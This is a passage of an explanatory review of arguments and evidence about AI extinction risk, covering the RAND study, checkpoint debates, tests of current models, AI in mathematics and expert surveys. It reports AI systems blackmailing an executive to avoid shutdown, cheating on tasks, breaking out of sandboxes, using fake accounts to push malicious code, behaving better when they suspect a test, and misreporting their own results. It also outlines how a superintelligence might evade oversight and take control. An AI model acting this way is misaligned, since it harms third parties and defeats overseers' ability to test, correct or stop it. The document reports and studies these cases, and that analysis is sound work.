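Scenarios often give little detail about how AI would kill everyone. In 2025, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined that step alone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They hypothesized at the start that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

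The team considered three ways an AI might cause human extinction: nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. Disease was a more plausible threat, but a pandemic that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To kill everyone, an AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but the team could not rule out extinction from a deliberate and far more extreme change to the atmosphere.

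The original hypothesis therefore failed, though only just. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about but not impossible. An AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that could do it
- the ability to win human help and hide its plan for long enough
- the ability to keep operating after human society had collapsed

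Vermeer thinks the danger does not justify shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits and the threat is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching for new diseases, all of which would help even if AI never became a threat.

The study is convincing about an attack on a world that people still control. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI already in control could take as long as it liked to find the remaining survivors. The main obstacle to extinction would then be the takeover, and dispersal would protect people much less. The study's requirement that AI must aim at extinction is also too strict. It fits the three routes the study examined, but waste heat from AI-run industry could make the Earth uninhabitable without any such aim.

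In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki explain why evidence of serious harm isn't enough to establish a risk of extinction. To cause extinction, a harmful event has to have large effects, spread, defeat attempts to stop it and become a catastrophe for civilisation, and people must then fail to survive or recover. Each step needs its own evidence. A cyberattack that shut down half the world's power stations would show that AI could do enormous damage, but we would learn little from it about whether isolated farming communities could feed themselves afterwards.

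Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of extinction, but their analysis shows that Carlsmith's estimate needs the most support at the single step from a trillion dollars of damage to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. Surviving in a remote place would not protect people from gradual disempowerment, which can happen without a disaster.

### Would people get a chance to stop it?

If catastrophe takes many steps, people may have many chances to prevent it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "checkpoints" objection. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors add that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips. It could manage without people only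 in a fully automated economy, and they could stop long before they built one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. He has since called AI an existential risk, mainly because people might misuse it.

Swoboda and colleagues think checkpoints would be of little use once a superintelligence existed. It might copy itself, persuade people to help it, make money on financial markets, break into computer systems, and become so deeply involved in power grids and banking that people could not safely switch it off.

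This reply is strongest against Schmidt. Its answer to Richards partly assumes what it needs to prove, because an AI that can buy electricity can't necessarily run a power station without people. An AI that killed its human suppliers too early would shut itself down. But that protects people only while AI depends on them, and it wouldn't stop an AI from taking control and keeping them at work.

Swoboda and colleagues have more hope for the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence. People would have to recognise that the next system was dangerous and then agree not to build it, and both would be difficult. New models have shown abilities that their developers didn't predict, and methods for looking inside a model can give explanations that are convincing but wrong. Competition makes agreement hard. When an open letter in 2023 asked AI companies to pause their most advanced work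 for six months, none did. That precedent is discouraging but only partial, since most people then saw the danger as distant. Companies and governments might respond differently after a serious accident.

Current evidence suggests that people can still prevent a loss of control to AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged existing systems incapable of causing such a loss. AI would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Researchers can test models for all of these abilities, but a model that had learned to hide its actions might also hide its abilities during the tests.

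## What tests and observation of existing AI show

No superintelligence exists to study, so researchers can only test current models and observe what happens where people already rely on them. The results are evidence about individual steps in the arguments, such as whether AI trained with current methods goes beyond its instructions, or whether people hand over decisions they would rather have kept.

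Such evidence also dates quickly. In February's *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves fast but evidence about its risks comes slowly, so governments may lock in useless rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. They wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. By December, leading models often finished tasks that take a person a day or more. They also judged that existing AI could not cause a loss of control, but newer models have since overtaken the ones they assessed.

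### Do models protect themselves?

In 2025 Anthropic had 16 models from several developers handle email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and several rival models did so in about 80 per cent or more.

Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other ways of avoiding shutdown, and critics thought it read like the plot of a thriller. One follow-up counts against the explanation that the models were only finishing the story. When Anthropic asked Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it decided the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it decided it was in a test. Still, Anthropic knew of no such case in ordinary use, where a model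 rarely comes across both a threat and a means of blackmail.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often openly refused to do the work. This is encouraging, but AISI warns that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success, and that its method might miss this. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection to all testing of weak systems, and more tests of the same kind would not answer it.

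Cheating is much easier to find. The Decoder reports that every frontier model AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model persisted to the point of trying to get into the institute's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

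A model that cheats to finish a task treats a restriction as an obstacle to its goal. This is instrumental convergence on a very small scale, although the model is not trying to survive or gain power. AISI also found that cheating depended substantially on how developers had trained a model, not only on how capable it was. This is more encouraging than if cheating had risen steadily with capability, because developers can change the training.

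### When the targets were real

In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, by asking it to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

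The rate of about one in five doesn't apply to ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general releases were off. The rate also varied greatly between models. Forkast reports 10 out-of-bounds runs out of 122, across seven models. If 9 of those were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, the other six models went out of bounds in one run out of 79.

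The model had often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it sincerely believed this, its attacks might be more a mistake than a sign of willingness to do harm. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran it again. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

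AISI's researchers conclude that bad behaviour in a test is important evidence even when the model appears to think that nothing is at stake. They seem right, since a guard who fires his gun because he has decided, on poor evidence, that it holds blanks is still dangerous. Mythos 5 had also concluded that nothing was at stake in July, in a case that involved real people.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents that are easier to excuse. Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, largely from tests and training, and found no other case as serious. Dividing four by 481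 million would not give the risk, because most of those runs gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Mythos 5.1, raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had left the company less certain.

Agents that OpenAI was running internally also acted outside their permitted environment in 2026. Chan and colleagues use the case to illustrate how people could lose oversight of AI as it takes over more AI research. The case supports the claim that containment can fail even at a leading company, and that agents may pursue an assigned task past the limits people have set. It does not show that the agents had long-term goals, wanted to keep existing or could have resisted a determined effort to stop them. An escape from a test environment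 makes Carlsmith's trillion-dollar disaster somewhat more plausible, but is far less serious than such a disaster.

### Safer, or better at spotting tests?

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about four months after AISI's test. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment for running software), it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. This improvement and the model's greater skill at finding software flaws are the main findings in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

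The obvious explanation is better training, but a more worrying one is that newer models are better at noticing when they are being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much each contributes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

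Suppose a model suspects a test 96 per cent of the time and behaves perfectly whenever it does, but otherwise misbehaves at the old rate of 39 per cent. Its overall rate of misbehaviour would be about 1.6 per cent, which is lower than the rate Anthropic measured. Suspicion of being tested could therefore, in principle, account for the whole fall from 39 per cent.

That is probably too gloomy, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought. Anthropic tried to measure how often the model acts on it by examining its internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), reports that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for another recent model, Opus 5.5. Yet Opus 5.5 did almost equally well in the weakened sandbox, at 3.3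 per cent. If wariness were the whole explanation, we might expect the less wary model to have done noticeably worse. Cheema complains that Anthropic has published little on how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or by how much.

In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but stricter safeguards, on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Peralice then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

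| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less even without the hint, which suggests that it had improved or that it already suspected what the hint would tell it. But the hint also had a strong effect on it, and hardly any on its predecessor. Peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. On a wider set of tasks, the grader marked a few of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating because the model had misreported the numbers in its own solutions. The model had seemed so honest that peralice first took these marks for grader errors.

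The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is good evidence that developers can change how a model behaves in a test, but much weaker evidence about how it behaves when it is sure nobody is testing it. Bengio and colleagues had already warned in February that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics also provides evidence about what happens to people when machines start doing their most admired work. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) writes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that the effort reportedly took as many as 10,000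 AI agents. In October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written manuscripts at once, and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration, which one of them posted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many areas, but they dispute the value of solving them this way. For generations, the solution of a famous problem was a reliable sign that somebody had understood something new, and other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the ideas until students could learn them. If AI supplies the answer without the understanding, a solution is no longer a reliable sign of new understanding.

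The medallists use "misalignment" to mean that AI companies want different things from mathematicians, not that AI has goals of its own. Everything they object to involved AI that was doing what its owners asked.

Klainerman shares their view of what proofs are for. In the 1820s Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the familiar kind solves fifth-degree equations. Évariste Galois then explained why, by studying the symmetries of the solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. By this standard, Klainerman finds the Navier–Stokes solution technically impressive but not very informative, because its flows are so unlike those of real fluids.

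Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb, and he suggests that mathematicians could study AI's proofs together in the same way. That is reasonable for one long proof, but mathematicians could absorb the classification as it was written over decades, whereas the October manuscripts arrived on a single day.

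The change has also unsettled how mathematicians earn credit and train their successors. Tristan Buckmaster, who had used AI in a related programme, described pressure to release results before there was time to turn the generated proofs into readable arguments. Klainerman fears that people will stop sharing early ideas if somebody else's AI can finish the work first. He also worries about doctoral students, who learn by extending what others have done. AI can now do much of this for them, so they might get the results without learning to think independently. Another Fields medallist, Hugo Duminil-Copin, said that the October release had "annihilated" his field.

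Mathematicians organised quickly. The International Mathematical Union had already endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) in June, and the medallists' text gathered over 7,000 signatures within a week. OpenAI's mass release came 25 days after that text, and the company has said more will follow. Klainerman wants mathematicians to make proper attribution and checking a condition of working with AI companies, and proposes an academic consortium to run AI tools that keep unpublished ideas private. These conditions work only while the companies need mathematicians. The companies still want experts to interpret results and vouch for their importance, but software can already check many proofs.

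Klainerman is nonetheless an optimist. He uses AI constantly in his research, and expects people to go on choosing the questions and inventing the concepts even if machines one day prove all the theorems. He argues that AI gets better only at objectives people set for it, and asks what objective could have led anyone to calculus or general relativity. He doubts an intelligence explosion for the same reason, because he thinks it would require AI to keep producing new frameworks without human help. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would propose new conjectures and definitions as well as proofs.

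Klainerman is right that solving old problems doesn't prove AI can invent new theories. But his question about calculus doesn't show that AI can't invent them. AI also may not need ideas on the scale of general relativity to improve itself a great deal, since much of its recent progress has come from better training and more computing power.

### Chess, Go and the rest of society

Chess and Go players faced superhuman machines much earlier. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, in 2016. Lee retired three years later and said that AI was an entity nobody could defeat. Most players kept playing. By the end of 2022, the largest chess website had more than 100 million members, and the best players now train with programs that none of them can beat.

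People kept playing chess because they enjoy the contest and because organisers can keep machines out, for example by banning a grandmaster who consults a phone during a game. Mathematics is only partly like this. Anyone can still enjoy working out a proof, but nobody can be the first to solve a problem that AI has already solved, and no organiser can keep AI away from the unsolved ones. Most work resembles chess even less. A company that needs its accounts done doesn't want to watch a person do them and would gain nothing from banning computers.

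Change will probably reach everyone else more slowly than it reaches mathematicians. Mathematics needs no laboratories, building permits or patients, and a proof is either right or wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting slow adoption apply to hospitals and courts but hardly to mathematics. The wider public can also use elections and laws to resist change, means that a small profession lacks.

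In another respect, mathematics is too mild an example. Universities still pay their mathematicians, and AI has not taken anyone's food or housing by proving theorems. But mathematicians have begun to lose their central place in their own field and some say over its direction. This took months, and it loosely resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. The case is fair evidence that a highly respected group can lose influence quickly without any AI rebelling, and that its protests may achieve little when the companies don't need its permission. It provides almost no evidence about whether people would survive a superintelligence.

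### Giving up judgement to a chatbot

People also hand decisions to AI one at a time, in private. *Who's in Charge* is the largest study of this so far. Its researchers, from Anthropic and elsewhere, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could lead people away from reality or from their own values:

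- The chatbot might encourage a false belief, for instance by confirming that a user's colleagues are spying on him.
- The user might let it make moral judgements, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- The user might let it take over personal actions, for instance by sending a break-up message it has written without changing a word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. The other two were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. When moderate risks are included, about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one of the three, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

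These figures measure what a conversation might lead to. The researchers also looked for signs that users had actually been affected, such as acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found users adopting a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and acting against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some people who had sent messages drafted by AI wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". Those who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them. The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret something never go back to tell the chatbot.

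If its users resembled Claude's, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 (0.076 per cent) with a severe risk of false beliefs. But a Claude model classified the conversations. Its rating fell within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of cases, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

Two other results are more worrying than the rates. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more highly than others. Developers use such ratings in training, so they may be rewarding behaviour that people later regret. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases also became more common in the conversations that users rated. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of people who send in ratings may have changed.

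None of this is disempowerment in the sense that matters for humanity's future. Someone who lets a chatbot write all her love letters has given up part of her life, but her employer still needs her work and her vote still counts. In the imaginary country whose households lost their influence to AI companies, a citizen might never ask a chatbot for advice, might hold accurate beliefs and act on his own values every day, and would still be powerless because no institution would need him. The researchers draw the same distinction, and describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and more structural than anything they measured.

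The two could still reinforce each other. Voters who let AI form their moral judgements would find it harder to notice that their institutions had stopped serving them, and if most of them asked the same few models, they would all err in the same direction. The approval ratings also show, on a small scale, the kind of incentive that Kulveit and colleagues fear, for companies to give people what they prefer now even if it leaves them with less control later. The study cannot show whether that pattern extends from private conversations to governments and markets.

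## What experts and forecasters expect

Researchers have asked people who know the field what they expect from AI, and the answers differ widely. In the largest repeated survey of AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5 per cent. Among leading figures in AI safety, the median estimate is 25 per cent. When another team asked thousands of researchers what worried them most about AI, only 3 per cent named existential risk. The surveys asked different people different questions, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

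### Early polls

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half thought the risk negligible, most of the others thought it substantial, and a few thought it overwhelming. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe this poll and report their own from 2012 and 2013, which 170 of the 549 people they invited answered. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average they gave 24 per cent to "extremely good" and 18 per cent to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

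The 18 per cent depends heavily on who replied:

| Group | Replies | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 18% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 6% |

About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted. The 8 per cent is probably closer to what senior technical researchers thought at the time, although 29 people are too few for a firm figure.

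In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used expert surveys to argue that human-level AI was likely by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, consider this circular because many of the experts had probably absorbed their expectations from Vinge and Kurzweil, whose sweeping extrapolations Bostrom had rejected. A survey can then appear to be independent evidence for an old assumption when it is only repeating it.

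### The largest repeated survey

Katja Grace led AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in six leading conferences and journals, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied. In June 2026, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still described the 2024 results as "coming soon", so researchers still use the 2023 figures, which a journal published in 2025.

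One version of the main question asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or lead to its "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Even without the top and bottom 5 per cent of answers, the range was 0 to 70 per cent.

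Other respondents received different wordings at random. The median answer was again 5 per cent when the question was limited to the next 100 years, but 10 per cent when it named human inability to control AI as the cause. Losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from that cause can't be more likely than one from any cause. Naming the cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

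About two-thirds of respondents still thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. AI Impacts found that the expected time until AI matched human performance had fallen by one to five decades, depending on the measure, in the fourteen months since the previous survey.

Some researchers objected to the survey itself. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had declined to take part because some questions required respondents to assume that people will build machines able to outperform humans at every task, and because he doubted that many respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who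 took part and regretted it, complained that the survey didn't include an explanation of how AI would cause extinction. Critics also suspected that people who already feared AI had been more eager to reply.

AI Impacts has a good answer to the suspicion that committed worriers produced the result. Its invitation did not mention risk, and it paid respondents to take part. More importantly, people who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. But this finding also weakens the result as expert judgement, because people who have barely considered a question are not experts on it. Grace also accepts that the question combines extinction with disempowerment, and sees some evidence that extinction accounts for only a small part of the total.

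### Superforecasters and specialists

To get more considered answers, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) ran a tournament on existential risks in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The participants argued in teams for months and could win prizes for persuasive reasoning. At the end, the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The debate had barely changed either group's estimates, which suggests that they didn't disagree only because they had different information.

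The institute now also runs a standing panel called LEAP, with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of its ninth wave, from May and June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the world's people die within five years. The median expert's answers depended on how fast AI advances before 2030:

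| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This is more useful than a single estimate because it separates how fast AI will advance from how dangerous the advance would be. But the question is only about deaths, so it would exclude a takeover that left everyone alive and include a pandemic that killed a billion people, even if humanity later recovered.

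In the same wave, superforecasters gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with 62 per cent among experts and 35 per cent among the public. Superforecasters and experts had differed in 2022 over whether harm could go as far as extinction. If AI progress is rapid, the panel's median expert also sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

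In the previous wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave on average a 35 per cent chance that AI's effect by 2040 would resemble that of electricity, and another 35 per cent that it would be at least as great as that of agriculture, which would be transformative change in Karnofsky's sense. Yet the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this, if it happened, only in 2050. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as affordable AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work.

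### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, distrust surveys that ask researchers for probabilities, because such surveys treat researchers as if they had special access to the future and give them no other way to describe the danger. In the summer of 2024 the team asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Their sample of 4,260 researchers most often mentioned malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) and jobs (7 per cent). Only 3 per cent were most worried about existential risk. In answer to another question, 87 per cent said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

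The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is good evidence that extinction is not the first thing on most AI researchers' minds, which a question about extinction could not have shown. But their inference that researchers tend to see AI as normal technology rather than as a potential superintelligence goes further than the evidence supports. Someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about fraud, which AI already makes easier. If every researcher thought this way, the median in Grace's survey would be 5 per cent and nobody would name existential risk in O'Donovan's. The analysis also counted "alignment and control" and "power concentration" separately from existential risk, at about 4 per cent each, although both are central to the argument about superintelligence.

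AI Impacts replies that O'Donovan and colleagues' results include only 4 per cent of the people they invited, compared with 15 per cent in its own survey, though in both surveys most of the researchers invited did not answer.

### Who answers

In February 2026, before a summit for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, 59 of them estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 per cent, the mean was 34 per cent, and the answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The median was five times that of Grace's respondents, who considered almost the same outcome. One possible reason is that people who think a danger is tiny rarely make a career of preventing it. Those who do may also understand the arguments better, and a survey can't separate the two explanations. Of the 59, 43 wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people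 from using AI to seize power, while on average the group leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports even higher estimates from an even more selective group, people who came to hear Soares talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from 40–60 per cent before the talk to 60–80 per cent afterwards. The question also asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which Grace's did not.

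The arguments at the event changed more minds among people new to the subject than among self-described experts. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people is a very small sample, but the pattern fits the 2022 tournament, where participants who already had considered views hardly changed them.

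### What counts as a catastrophe

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of "doom" that range from under 0.01 per cent for LeCun to 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Like the list that Amadori and colleagues reproduced, it mixes different outcomes. Its 46 per cent for Christiano was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave an AI takeover less than half that chance.

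*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest figure, 21.5 per cent, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design. These figures are higher than Grace's 5 per cent, but they include much less severe outcomes. "Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost, and humanity has survived many events of that size.

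Estimates of extinction risk also depend on the form in which people give them. AI Impacts describes an experiment in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Some respondents who write "5 per cent" may therefore mean "very unlikely". AI Impacts replies that anyone who meant a ten-thousandth of one per cent, but felt obliged to give a whole number, would write 0 or 1 rather than 5. This is a fair point about the median, but it doesn't explain how a change of format could make so large a difference.

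Professional forecasters can get the wording wrong too. In the first LEAP report, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later describe AI progress as rapid, then presented their answers as the probability of rapid progress. The two can differ, because someone might expect a quarter of the panel to call progress rapid while being certain that the majority would not. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced it.

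### Asking the machines

In November 2026, Kauk put the question from Grace's survey to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than the researchers'. Most of the models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. Answers rose somewhat with the price of the model, which tends to reflect capability, from 7 per cent for the cheapest to about 13 per cent for the most expensive.

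Counting this as 241 more expert opinions would be a mistake, because the models learned from overlapping text. That text probably included the published surveys, and 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasters. Kauk considers whether capable models' answers are beginning to reflect information about their own abilities, but finds that the data do not show this. A more immediate concern is that people who ask a chatbot about the risk will usually get a figure near 10 per cent, and may mistake it for a consensus among human experts, who have never reached one.

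### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Some see AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always switch off, while others see it as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. Many knew little of the safety literature, and 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those less familiar with such ideas were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments rather than from rejecting them.

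The evidence that knowing about AI risk makes people more worried is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it. When Field gave participants short readings, including one by Russell on the dangers of AI, their opinions barely changed. The labels "worried" and "sceptical" are also too crude. In the survey, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

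Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked at the arguments themselves. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into separate premises, and then compared optimists with pessimists. For existential risk, they examined almost 7,500 pairs of conflicting arguments and identified the premises on which each pair first diverged:

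| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of underlying disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is desirable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and they may leave their values unstated, although the method tries to fill in missing premises. But Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project, in which small groups of experts with opposing views worked together for months, also traced the dispute mainly to disagreements about forecasts and causes and produced little agreement.

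They suggest that evidence could narrow such disagreements. It may narrow those about the speed of progress, which everyone can watch, but it is much harder to safely test whether humanity could recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

### Public statements

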